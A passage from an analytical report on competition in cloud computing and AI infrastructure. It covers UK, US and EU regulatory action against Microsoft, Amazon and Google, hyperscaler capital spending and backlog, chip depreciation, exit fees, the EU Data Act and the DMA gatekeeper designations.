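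The CMA must make its final decision by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026). If it goes ahead, Microsoft will be the third company with this status, after Google and Apple. The subjects the CMA would then examine for possible rules include AI features in office software, cloud licensing, interoperability, communication tools and security.

### The American inquiry and the Teams case

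In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened a broad inquiry into Microsoft in late 2024. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that the agency had sent Microsoft's competitors formal demands for information about software licensing and the bundling of AI, security and identity products with Windows and Office. The FTC had not brought a case at that point, and its questions indicate suspicions rather than findings.

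The European Union has already dealt with an earlier Microsoft bundle. In 2020 Slack, a workplace messaging service, complained that Microsoft was tying its own service, Teams, to its office suites. In September 2025 the European Commission accepted binding commitments from Microsoft to sell suites without Teams at suitably lower prices, make Teams work better with competing products, and let customers take their data elsewhere. Microsoft has chosen to apply the commitments worldwide, but the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) says they are not legally enforceable in the UK.

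The anonymous provider quotes the Commission as reasoning, in part, that firms using Teams alongside a rival tend to settle on one product over time, and are likely to choose the one that is already installed and seems free. If that is also true of AI assistants, the fact that many firms now use both Copilot and ChatGPT is weaker evidence of lasting competition than it seems.

Paid Copilot is a weaker case than Teams because customers can see its price and most have declined to pay it. Copilot Chat is closer to Teams because it is already installed and apparently free. But it does less than the paid version, so a firm that wants an assistant to search its mail still has to decide which company's product to buy. The Teams case took five years to go from complaint to commitments, while the number of paid Copilot seats doubled in six months.

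## What company accounts show about AI spending and backlog

Another part of the lock-in argument is that spending on AI infrastructure protects the companies that can afford it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, regularly publish how much they spend and how much customers have promised to pay them.

### Where the money goes

Capital spending (capex) is what a company pays for things it will use for years, such as buildings and servers. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion and Microsoft about $170 billion. The table shows each company's capex for its most recent quarter beside its cloud revenue.

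| July to September 2026 | Capex, whole company | Cloud revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.9 billion | $46.0 billion (AWS) |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $30.7 billion (Google Cloud) |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $33.2 billion (Azure) |

Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet together spent $1.57 on capital expenditure for every dollar of cloud revenue. Amazon's capital expenditure figure comes from a Chinese-language account of its results call, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026). Microsoft's comes from *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026), and Alphabet's from *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

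Some of the companies' capital spending does not serve cloud customers. Amazon says most of its capex goes to AWS, but the total also covers robots, semiconductors and satellites (D'Innocenzio, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, 2026). Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that the vast majority of Microsoft's AI computing goes to OpenAI under long contracts, and that Microsoft's own AI projects use more than Amazon's do. Alphabet's servers also run Search and YouTube. Chief executive Sundar Pichai said in October that frontier research at Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, gets priority for computing, which can limit Google Cloud's sales in the short term (EconoTimes, *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens*, 2026).

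Total capital expenditure overstates what these companies are building for customers, because it includes machines they use themselves, such as those training Gemini. But if custom demand fell, Alphabet could use the spare machines for its own products, while a company that only rents out computing would have to leave them idle.

Amazon's and Alphabet's capex now exceeds the cash their operations bring in. Amazon's free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex) was minus $42.4 billion in the year to September, compared with plus $14.8 billion a year earlier, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion in the latest quarter. Alphabet raised $84.8 billion from investors in June and expects its capex to reach $300 billion in 2027. Few newcomers could raise that much, but Alphabet itself now depends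 on investors' willingness to wait for returns.

### Backlog

Backlog, reported in company accounts as remaining performance obligations, is contracted revenue that the company has not yet earned. Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* explains that the company's backlog figure relates mainly to Google Cloud and excludes contracts that customers can cancel and those with an original term of a year or less.

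| End of September 2026 | Backlog | Growth in a year | Years of revenue at the latest rate | Share owed by AI developers and related companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $578 billion | Over 100% | 3.1 | Perhaps 24% (Anthropic and OpenAI) |
| Alphabet | $568 billion | About 266% | 4.6 | 3% from Crux AI, plus whatever Anthropic owes |
| Microsoft, all commercial products | $677 billion | 73% | 2.6 | Perhaps 33–49% (OpenAI) |

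The Microsoft total comes from the company's *FY27 Q1* results release, which gives neither an average contract length nor OpenAI's share. As a rough substitute for contract length, the "years of revenue" column divides the backlog by four times the latest quarter's cloud revenue. For Microsoft, it uses the broader Microsoft Cloud figure of $63.9 billion because the company's backlog includes office software.

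The figures in the last column are mostly inferred. For Microsoft, the figure relies on a May estimate by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues that OpenAI's commitments were 2.5 times Azure's annual revenue. That revenue was about $90 billion in September 2025 and $133 billion a year later, so OpenAI's part was between $224 billion and $332 billion. For AWS, the figure adds Anthropic's promise of $100 billion to OpenAI's original $38 billion. Amazon's reported backlog may not include all of that, and OpenAI has already used some of its share. But the sum also leaves out OpenAI's later plan to use two gigawatts of Amazon's chips.

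Crux AI, a joint venture that Google partly owns, accounts for $16.8 billion of Alphabet's backlog, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic probably accounts for much more. It has committed at least $269 billion to Amazon, Microsoft and Google combined. Adding the estimates for OpenAI brings the two developers' commitments to between $531 billion and $639 billion, or roughly a third of the three companies' combined backlog.

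Google Cloud shows how unevenly these totals can grow. Its backlog was $155 billion in September 2025, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud Q3 revenue surges 34% as backlog hits $155 billion*. In the first quarter of 2026 it nearly doubled from the previous quarter, to more than $460 billion, according to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). Adding $200 billion in three months would have taken more than 350 agreements the size of Lyft's with AWS.

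### Why backlog is a poor measure of lock-in

Backlog measures how much customers have committed to spend, and the customers with the longest and largest commitments are not necessarily the ones who would find it hardest to leave. Suppose an insurer spends $10 million a year with Google Cloud on one-year contracts. It adds nothing to the backlog, even though it has built everything there and would need two years to move. An AI developer that commits to spend $10 billion a year for ten years adds $100 billion, even if it also rents from two other clouds and could move its work between them.

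In the year to June 2026, Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from OpenAI, including revenue-sharing payments (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ*). It earned about another $10 billion from OpenAI in the next quarter, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), but that site uses AI to help write its articles, so the figure needs some caution. If it is right, OpenAI supplied about 11% of Microsoft's revenue that quarter but a third to a half of its backlog.

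It is therefore hard to tell much about Microsoft's other customers from its 73% backlog growth. A year earlier, the backlog was about $391 billion, some of which OpenAI already owed. Without OpenAI, the backlog in September 2026 was between $345 billion and $453 billion, so commitments from ordinary businesses might have grown quickly or hardly at all.

Large spending commitments can also leave the seller exposed to the buyer. At the end of June, OpenAI owed Microsoft $6 billion in unpaid bills, about a quarter of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI for the year. A balance that size is not alarming when a customer's bills are rising fast, but Microsoft would have a strong reason to agree if OpenAI asked for easier terms. An insurer that fell behind on a $10 million commitment would have much less bargaining power.

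A better test would use the backlog from ordinary businesses alone, along with their renewal rate and the discounts they get. The published totals show none of these. Renewals add to the backlog whether a firm has no choice or threatened to leave and got a much better price.

### Scarce capacity

The simplest way AI spending could lock in customers is by giving some of them computing power that no other company can supply. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said customers had booked AWS's capacity for the rest of 2026 and most of 2027 (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon earnings preview*). Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or more than two million a year, and Jassy said customers take the capacity almost as fast as Amazon adds it.

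When capacity is short, customers who booked early get it first. A firm that has reserved capacity on AWS may keep it even if it prefers Google's service, because Google may have none available. If the firm left and later wanted to return, AWS might have given its old capacity to another customer. Pichai said Google plans its infrastructure two to three years ahead, so a shortage can last for much of a typical cloud contract.

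But shortages also push customers to other providers. A firm that can't get enough computing from its main cloud has to open an account with another, and once its engineers have set up their systems there, the second cloud is a real alternative. Google turns away some business when it gives DeepMind priority for computing capacity, and AWS is an obvious place for those customers to go. Scarcity therefore protects only companies with capacity available, and only until supply catches up.

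### In-house chips

All three companies buy AI chips from Nvidia and also design their own. AWS says Amazon's Trainium chips handled more than half of Bedrock's token usage by November 2025. Amazon says customers who used Trainium or Graviton, its general-purpose processor, saved over $2 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That equals about 4% of AWS's revenue, though the customers who use these chips most could be saving a much larger share of their spending.

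Cheaper chips let a cloud provider cut its prices or keep more profit, but they don't make it harder for most customers to leave. The insurer that calls Claude on Bedrock doesn't program the chip, so it has no software to rewrite if it moves. A company that runs its own models on Trainium would have work to do, but Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say moving a model to the chip typically takes days, not months.

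Amazon and Google are also starting to offer their AI chips outside their own clouds. Google now installs systems built on its chip, the TPU, in customers' own data centres and offers them through Oracle and Crux AI (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). Google Cloud has just over 100 significant TPU customers. Amazon plans to offer its Trainium chip outside AWS by the end of 2027. Offering the chips elsewhere would make little sense if their main purpose were to keep customers in the companies' clouds.

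### Profits during the build-out

Profit margins have risen even as spending has increased sharply. AWS kept 39% of its revenue as operating profit in the third quarter, up from about 35% a year earlier, and Google Cloud's margin rose from 24% to 36%. These figures are consistent with the idea that scale keeps competitors away. The CMA had already found that AWS and Microsoft earned returns above their cost of capital.

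These figures could also reflect a temporary shortage, in which any company with chips to rent can charge high prices. Google Cloud's margin also excludes much of the cost of developing Gemini, which Alphabet reports elsewhere in its accounts. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues therefore call the margin's improvement "an illusion".

Under accounting rules, a company subtracts the price of a server from its profit gradually, over the years it expects to use the server. This is called depreciation. After two years of record purchases, much of the cost has yet to be subtracted from profit.

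### Do low prices now buy lock-in later?

*The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, an October 2025 draft paper on the website of Georgetown University's Knight-Georgetown Institute, argues that companies depreciate AI chips over five or six years, although the chips are useful for only one to three. In its account, this makes profits look higher than they are, so investors keep supplying money and cloud providers can rent computing to AI developers too cheaply. The developers in turn sell AI to businesses below its true cost. By the time prices have to rise, the businesses have built their work around the product and can't easily leave.

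The paper's example is a company that invests $100 billion a year, half of it in computing hardware. Spreading the $50 billion hardware cost over three years results in an annual expense of $16.7 billion, compared with $8.3 billion over six years. The paper calls the $8.3 billion difference a "capital subsidy" and puts it at $25 billion a year for the whole industry.

That calculation covers only one year's purchases. The company buys another $50 billion of hardware each year after that, so the gap first grows and then closes.

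| Year | Depreciation over three years | Depreciation over six years | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $16.7 billion | $8.3 billion | $8.3 billion |
| 2 | $33.3 billion | $16.7 billion | $16.7 billion |
| 3 | $50.0 billion | $25.0 billion | $25.0 billion |
| 4 | $50.0 billion | $33.3 billion | $16.7 billion |
| 5 | $50.0 billion | $41.7 billion | $8.3 billion |
| 6 | $50.0 billion | $50.0 billion | None |

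Over the first three years, the decisive period in the paper's argument, the gap is twice as large as the paper's estimate. It disappears by the sixth year unless spending keeps growing. But the word "subsidy" is misleading, because depreciation brings in no cash. Amazon pays for its servers when it buys them, and investors can see the result in its negative free cash flow.

The evidence on how long chips last is thin. The paper's evidence on wear comes from an anonymous Google architect, who said heavily used chips last one to two years, or three at most. On obsolescence, the paper estimates that answering a request costs about five times as much on Nvidia's H100 chip as on the GB200, which came out two years later. That would make the H100 worthless if everyone could get a GB200, but a cloud provider with no spare capacity can still rent out its old chips. The paper also says Google depreciates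 computer equipment over four years, but Alphabet's own figure for servers is six.

Even if chips last only three years, AWS as a whole doesn't seem to be selling below cost. Amazon's capex was $128 billion in 2025, and AWS depreciates its servers over five years. Suppose that half of Amazon's capex in 2025 and 2026 bought computing hardware, all for AWS. Cutting the life of that hardware to three years would add nearly $6 billion to AWS's quarterly costs. Its operating profit would fall from $17.8 billion to about $12 billion, still 26% of revenue. (This estimate includes all of 2026's purchases, although the year hasn't ended, but leaves out those from before 2025.) The average could still hide a cheap deal for one AI developer, and the paper gives no contract prices that would reveal one.

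Developers sold at a loss at first. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on inference was minus 94% in 2024, meaning it spent $1.94 on computing for each dollar of sales. The margin rose to 38% in 2025 and to the mid-60s in 2026. This resembles the pattern in the theory of switching costs, in which sellers charge low prices at first and higher prices later, but cheaper computing could have raised the margin without any price rise for existing customers.

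The paper's largest number, an annual revenue gap of over $1.5 trillion by 2030, rests on a mistake. The paper calculates the revenue the industry needs by dividing yearly capital costs of up to $350 billion by a required return of 15–20%, which gives about $2 trillion. But a 20% return on $350 billion is $70 billion. The calculation therefore can't show that the industry will fail to earn back what it spends, though it may still fail to, especially now that three companies plan to spend nearly $600 billion in one year.

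### Three forecasts about switching

The paper sets out three possible futures. In the first, models keep improving with more computing power, and the companies with the largest data centres stay ahead because their models are better. In the second, models stop improving but customers are stuck with their early choices. In the third, models stop improving and customers can switch easily, so the low early prices waste money but do no lasting harm. The paper considers the second future the most likely and calls the first "increasingly implausible".

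Models have kept improving in 2026, which is evidence for the first future. Big spenders could still benefit in that future, but they would do so because customers want their products. Model use has changed rapidly, which shows that no developer has a secure lead yet. Jassy expects that within two or three years six to eight models will be able to handle at least 95% of workloads, and says that customers want to avoid lock-in to one (Millward (2026), in *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). Amazon has an interest in that outcome because it earns money on Bedrock whichever model is most popular.

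The paper also treats Microsoft and OpenAI as one coalition and Amazon and Anthropic as another, which was reasonable in 2025. But a business that built its work around GPT can now buy it from AWS, so low prices for GPT no longer tie it to Azure. The paper's list of switching costs describes leaving a cloud fairly well but changing models less well, since nearly half of the companies in VentureBeat's survey had changed models in a working application within a year.

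### How newcomers got in

Specialist GPU clouds rent out graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that Nvidia makes for AI, and offer few of the other services that a hyperscaler sells. The best known, CoreWeave, entered the cloud market despite the need for huge data centres. By the third quarter of 2026 it had 2% of the market, or more than $3 billion in quarterly revenue.

CoreWeave had major support from Nvidia and OpenAI. Nvidia owned about 7% of CoreWeave, which bought at least 250,000 Nvidia chips for about $7.5 billion, and OpenAI signed contracts with CoreWeave worth $22.4 billion. According to the Georgetown paper, Nvidia was also investing in OpenAI, so some of Nvidia's money may have returned to it through OpenAI's payments to CoreWeave and CoreWeave's chip purchases. Google supports newcomers in a different way. It has guaranteed $98.5 billion of other companies' data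 centre and power equipment costs, which it may have to pay if they don't.

These newcomers mostly compete for AI developers, not insurers. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimated in May that the three hyperscalers together took in more than $10 billion a year from selling AI by the token, while Oracle and the specialist clouds had almost no such business. They also report disappointing profits at Oracle and CoreWeave. So spending on AI infrastructure has not kept rivals out of renting chips. Replacing AWS for an insurer also requires databases, access controls and billing, and CoreWeave's growth is poor evidence that these are easy to supply.

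Open-weight models let smaller companies reach ordinary businesses. Firms such as Together AI, Fireworks and Baseten run these models for customers without training one or getting a developer's permission. If the insurer's application works well on an open model, the insurer can pay whichever company is cheapest to run the model and leave its files in AWS.

Short-lived chips may help newcomers too. If chips are obsolete after three years, the hyperscalers must keep replacing theirs, so the billions they spent in 2024 offer them little protection in 2027. The Georgetown paper argues the opposite. After the telecoms crash of 2001, new companies bought fibre-optic cables cheaply and used them for decades, but three-year-old AI chips would be nearly worthless to a buyer. That is true of the chips, but the paper's breakdown puts 40% of AI infrastructure spending into power, cooling and construction,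 and Alphabet expects its buildings to last between seven and 40 years. A newcomer could buy a bankrupt company's data centre, with its grid connection, and fill it with new chips.

### What happens if supply catches up

Cloud providers pay most of the cost of an AI chip before it does any work. In an invented example, renting out a chip costs a provider $3 an hour, of which $2.40 covers the purchase price and 60 cents covers electricity and upkeep. The provider can charge more than $3 when customers are queuing, but if chips are idle, it gains by renting them out at any price above 60 cents. Several companies with spare chips would push prices down towards 60 cents, and customers free to switch providers would benefit most.

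Falling inference prices might at first tie customers with spending commitments more closely to their cloud. Suppose the insurer has committed to spend $10 million a year with AWS and expects to use $7 million of ordinary services and $3 million of inference. If the price of inference halves and usage stays the same, it will spend only $8.5 million, leaving a shortfall of $1.5 million. It then has a good reason to buy more from AWS, even though other clouds have become cheaper too. When the agreement ends, the insurer can ask for a lower minimum, and AWS will have idle chips and a strong reason to keep its business.

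## What changing the rules has shown so far

If AI chips become plentiful and prices fall, the customers who can change provider will gain the most. Since 2024, lawmakers, regulators and the cloud companies have removed some of the obstacles to leaving, and each removal roughly tests how much that obstacle mattered. If egress fees kept customers from leaving, more should leave once the fees are gone. If few do, either they are content or something else is stopping them.

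### A legal right to leave

The EU's Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025. It covers rented infrastructure, platform services and some finished software, and it binds Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Customers can end a contract whatever its terms, even if they signed it before the Act applied, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The narrow exceptions include services built mostly for one customer and services supplied for a limited time for testing.

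Suppose the insurer operates in the EU and wants to move its claims application from AWS to another cloud. It first gives notice, and AWS can't require more than two months. A transition period follows, which usually lasts 30 days but can last up to seven months in exceptional cases, according to Deloitte Legal. The contract ends when the switch succeeds, according to the text of Article 25 reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy. The insurer then has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data. The process could take about four months, or ten if AWS needs the longest transition.

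The contract must also list all the data that the customer can take away. The provider can withhold data about the internal workings of its service if exporting it might reveal trade secrets, but not if withholding it would delay the switch, according to the text on the law firm Hannes Snellman's website.

These rules only partly reduce the technical barriers. AWS has published an online register of the formats in which customers can export data from its more than 200 services. The insurer's engineers can look up what format their exported files will be in, but they still have to rewrite the access rules and adapt the application to another company's database.

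### What leaving early can still cost

A customer's right to leave is worth less if leaving is expensive. According to *Navigating the EU Data Act* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, the Act does not prohibit fixed-term contracts or early termination fees, but it raises questions about whether such fees are proportionate. Goodwin has the same doubts about terms that make departing customers repay past discounts. Deloitte Legal also thinks providers can charge "proportionate early termination penalties", though it finds some ambiguities between the Act's language versions.

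The Act gives no formula for what is proportionate, and the sums at stake are large. Suppose the insurer has committed to spend $10 million a year for three years and wants to leave after the first. It stores 500 terabytes, and AWS charges a hypothetical 5 cents a gigabyte to transfer the data out.

| Possible charge | Amount |
|---|---|
| Egress fee | $25,000 |
| Repayment of a 10% discount on the first year | About $1.1 million |
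| Half of one year's commitment | $5 million |
| Everything still owed under the commitment | $20 million |

The third charge is based on the AWS exit clause that Redress Compliance documented. That clause also required 180 days' notice, about three times the Act's maximum. Losing the discount or paying the full $20 million would each cost the customer far more than the egress fee. A provider that took back the discount would recover only what the customer gained by promising to stay, but collecting the full $20 million is much harder to call proportionate, because the provider would be charging for services it never supplied.

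It is also unclear whether a shortfall payment counts as a termination penalty. A customer that moves one database out of AWS hasn't ended its spending commitment, so AWS could argue that the payment is part of the agreed price.

The Act may change before a court settles these points. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the Data Act along with privacy and AI rules, according to Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026). The original proposal would relax the switching rules mainly for custom-built services and smaller providers under older contracts, so it would change little for a hyperscaler's standard services. The Council of the EU announced the member states' position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that they still had to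 negotiate with the European Parliament.

### Leaving a cloud and using two

Nordqvist (2026) reports in *EU cloud switching fees end in January* that from 12 January 2027, providers can no longer charge for switching. The ban includes egress fees for moving to another provider or to the customer's own machines. Until then, providers can recover costs directly linked to the switch.

Providers can still charge firms that use two clouds at once, such as one that copies data from AWS to Google Cloud every night. Stevens (2026), in *What the Data Act Actually Changes on 12 January 2027*, cites Article 34 as the rule on these charges, which may not exceed the provider's cost. According to the CMA, Microsoft has applied that limit to standard transfers from Azure in both the UK and the EU since September 2025.

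The Act therefore bans one fee and caps the other. In the model by Biglaiser, Crémer and colleagues, a ban could cause too much switching, but this seems unlikely because so few UK customers switch providers each year. Their warning that providers may respond to a ban by making their tools less compatible is more relevant.

Because egress fees depend on how much data moves, they are almost irrelevant to a firm that wants to call a rival's model, but they matter to one that wants to move its document archive or keep a full copy of it in a second cloud. Suppose the insurer keeps its files in AWS but sends a million prompts a month to Gemini, each with 10,000 tokens of text. That is roughly 40 gigabytes, which would cost $2 to transfer at 5 cents a gigabyte. Processing the prompts would cost $10,000 at a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens.

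The three companies began to waive exit fees before the law required it. In January 2024, Google stopped charging these fees to customers who closed their accounts, and AWS and Microsoft introduced their own waivers that March. In September 2025, Google made transfers between clouds free for customers in the EU and the UK who use several providers at once.

These early waivers make the January ban a poor test of whether egress fees kept customers from leaving. Most of the hyperscalers' customers could already leave without paying the fee, so a count of departures before and after 12 January may show no change even if the fees used to be a serious obstacle.

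### The changes for British customers

The UK has no equivalent of the Data Act. Instead, on 31 March 2026, the CMA accepted voluntary changes from AWS and Microsoft and put off deciding whether to investigate their cloud businesses under its newer powers.

| Change for UK customers | AWS | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Time to move data out free of charge | 180 days, up from 90 | 180 days, up from 60 |
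| Smallest move that qualifies | One service | One service |
| Transfers between clouds in regular use | At cost, with some free on a direct link | At cost, now including its premium network |
| How it becomes a contractual right | An addendum that applies automatically | Amended contracts within two months |
| Planned direct links | Google at once, Microsoft in summer 2026 | AWS by summer 2026, Google in early 2027 |

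Letting customers move a single service free of charge may matter more than the extra months. Few firms leave a cloud all at once, and a waiver that required that would help only those with the least reason to worry about paying for two clouds during the move.

The companies' voluntary promises to the CMA are not binding, as Tech Policy Press noted. The CMA therefore could not use them to punish a company that stopped offering the promised terms to new customers, but a customer whose contract includes free switching can insist on it.

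When the CMA reviewed progress in October, AWS and Microsoft had dropped the fees for customers moving to another provider and had begun to link their data centres to those of rivals, according to *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026). Amazon had expected its link with Azure by summer, but in mid-October it still described the link as in "public preview" (Amazon, 2026). It did not apply that label to its links with Google Cloud and Oracle.

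Amazon's list of improvements also includes several that make it easier to move to AWS or stay there. One tool reads an application's source code and drafts its AWS access rules. This saves work for a firm building on AWS, but it creates more rules in AWS's own format, which the firm would have to rebuild if it moved to another provider. Another tool lets an application use its AWS identity to authenticate with outside services. This makes a second cloud easier to use, but the customer still manages identities in AWS.

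The CMA now wants both companies to make it easier to manage logins and access across clouds and to move systems between providers. In a questionnaire on 19 November, it asked developers about their use of identity and access management and of Kubernetes, widely used open-source software that runs applications across many machines. It also asked how easily they could switch between cloud services, with answers due by 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026).

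Kubernetes is a useful test of how much common standards help customers switch clouds. All three companies offer it, so a firm that has packaged an application for Kubernetes on AWS can run the same package on Google Cloud. But the application usually also depends on storage, networking and permissions that AWS supplies in its own way. If developers report that they can move the package easily but not the permissions, a regulator could write a rule for permissions specifically.

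### Has switching increased?

When the CMA accepted the changes in March, it wrote that their effectiveness "remains to be seen". AWS and Microsoft agreed to give the CMA data on how many customers use the new schemes. Amazon's October update describes about a dozen new tools and services, but neither it nor Stanciuc's account of the CMA's review gives the number of customers who have moved a service out of AWS.

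The CMA's count of multi-cloud customers covers 2023, before the first waivers. Repeating it with 2026 customer lists would show whether more firms now use two clouds, but not why. AI could have raised the number even without the waivers, since an AWS customer that wanted Gemini had to open an account elsewhere.

A comparison between countries would be more informative, and AWS has the records to make one. British customers received a longer free period in March 2026, while customers in other countries, such as the United States, did not. If departures from AWS then rose in Britain but stayed flat in the United States, the change in terms would be a likely cause.

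Even a clear result would need careful interpretation, because removing one of several obstacles to switching may have no visible effect until the others are gone too. For example, a firm with two years left on its commitment and a thousand access rules to rewrite would stay whether or not it had to pay egress fees.

### Free exits and expensive software

Critics of the waivers make a similar point about Microsoft's software, some of which costs more on rival clouds. Suppose a firm pays $1 million a year for database licences on Azure and would pay 20% more for them on AWS. If it stores as much data as the insurer, the waiver would save it $25,000 in egress fees once, but moving would add $200,000 to its costs every year, so the waiver gives it little reason to move.

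Rivals also doubt the voluntary approach. Civo's chief executive, Mark Boost, said that arrangements outside the CMA's formal powers "will not provide real impact", according to IT Pro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction*. The Open Cloud Coalition wanted "swift action" if the companies broke their promises. Civo and the coalition would both gain from tougher rules on AWS and Microsoft.

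Kip Meek, who chaired the CMA's cloud inquiry, defended the decision to The Stack as "perfectly sensible and pragmatic", because voluntary changes reduce the risk that a remedy has unintended consequences. That concern is reasonable, especially for technical rules, since a badly chosen standard could delay new features for every customer.

Microsoft replied that the market was already "intensely competitive", with heavy investment by Amazon, Google, Oracle and newer companies. In *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice* (2026), Microsoft called it ironic that Google, which had complained about Microsoft, grew faster than either Amazon or Microsoft in the last quarter of 2025. Amazon says that customers "should have the freedom to choose" and that its new tools give them that freedom.

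Google's growth shows that a rival can win a lot of business despite Microsoft's licensing terms, but not that it can win the firms that depend most on Microsoft's databases. AI spending accounts for much of recent cloud growth, and a company that rents Google's chips to train a model needs no SQL Server licence. The waiver and the licensing terms affect different customers, and an overall growth rate combines both groups.

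### The European gatekeeper decision

The European Commission designated AWS and Azure as gatekeepers on 8 December 2026. This goes further than the waivers because it brings binding duties and possible fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. The companies have six months to comply, until early June 2027.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) normally applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Those thresholds suit app stores better than cloud services, whose users are hard to count. An insurer, for example, may be one AWS customer but serve a million policyholders through it. The Commission therefore investigated the two companies individually, as the law allows, and designated them although they fell short of the thresholds.

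The main finding of the European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* is that customers depend strongly on AWS and Azure because of their size and the breadth of their services, and that "proprietary technical features in particular" make switching difficult. The CMA, which examined the market separately, also found that technical differences were a barrier, and blamed them more than spending commitments.

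The two regulators differ more on AI. In 2025 the CMA thought AI played a limited role in customers' choice of cloud. In June 2026 the European Commission provisionally called Amazon's and Microsoft's AI tools and partnerships "a decisive factor in cloud procurement" and said AWS and Azure appeared to keep much of the extra demand AI creates. The year between the two statements may explain part of the difference.

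Market shares give the Commission's second point only weak support. Synergy estimates that AWS and Microsoft had 49% of the worldwide market in the third quarter of 2025 and 45% a year later, while quarterly spending grew by roughly $60 billion. They therefore took about 38% of the growth, which is a large part of the new demand but well below their starting share. Because the figures are worldwide and include AI developers renting chips, the two companies may have done better among ordinary European businesses.

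The DMA's authors wrote most of its duties with consumer platforms in mind. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, picks out two articles that could apply directly to the cloud:

- Article 6(6) bars a gatekeeper from restricting users who want to switch between applications and services that they reach through its platform. Kirkwood thinks the Commission could use it to unbundle a cloud's software. For AI models it would mostly protect a move that is already easy, such as replacing Claude with GPT on Bedrock.
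- Article 6(9) requires data portability that is continuous and in real time. The insurer could use it to keep an up-to-date copy of its claims files in a second cloud, ready for a move or an outage.

Both articles protect "end users", whom the DMA distinguishes from "business users", who use a platform to reach their own customers. The insurer seems to be an end user when its staff handle claims on AWS, and a business user when it sells policies through a website hosted there. The Commission will have to decide how far these duties extend to the companies that sign cloud contracts.

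A third duty, in Article 6(13), forbids disproportionate conditions for ending a service and could apply to spending commitments. But it covers a gatekeeper's "general" conditions, and large customers negotiate their own addenda, so AWS could argue that it doesn't cover an individual exit penalty.

Foo reported that Amazon plans to challenge the decision in court. A challenge would not normally suspend the decision, so AWS will probably have to comply while it waits for a judgment. Microsoft has complained that the Commission ignored Google. That complaint looks stronger on worldwide figures, where Google is only three percentage points behind Microsoft, than in Europe, where Google's share was much smaller in 2024. Still, because the Commission left Google out, EU customers of Google Cloud have the Data Act's right to leave but none of the protections that come with designation.

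Kirkwood reports that the Commission is still examining whether the DMA's duties suit the cloud. It opened this inquiry in November 2025, with help from the Dutch competition authority, on the same day as its two investigations of Amazon and Microsoft. AWS and Microsoft must therefore prepare to follow rules that the Commission may later find ineffective or want to change.

### Which barriers the rules reach

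| Rule or change | Committed-spend discounts | Technical barriers | Bundles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Act | Leaves the discounts alone; may limit exit penalties | Partly, through export formats and help with moving | No |
| Exit-fee waivers since 2024 | No | No | No |
| UK changes of March 2026 | No | Partly, through direct links between clouds | No |
| DMA designations | Perhaps, through the rule on ending a service | Partly, through live data copies | Perhaps for cloud software; office suites are outside the designation |

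The UK's proposed powers over Microsoft's business software could reach the last column.

None of these measures changes the discounts. This is consistent with the CMA's finding that the discounts do no harm, but it means nobody has yet observed how customers would behave without them. A ruling on exit penalties could provide the first evidence. If a court limited these penalties to the discount a customer had already received, firms with years left on their commitments could leave much more cheaply, while firms whose commitments had just ended would be unaffected. If departures then rose only among firms with years left, that would show that the contracts had kept them from leaving.
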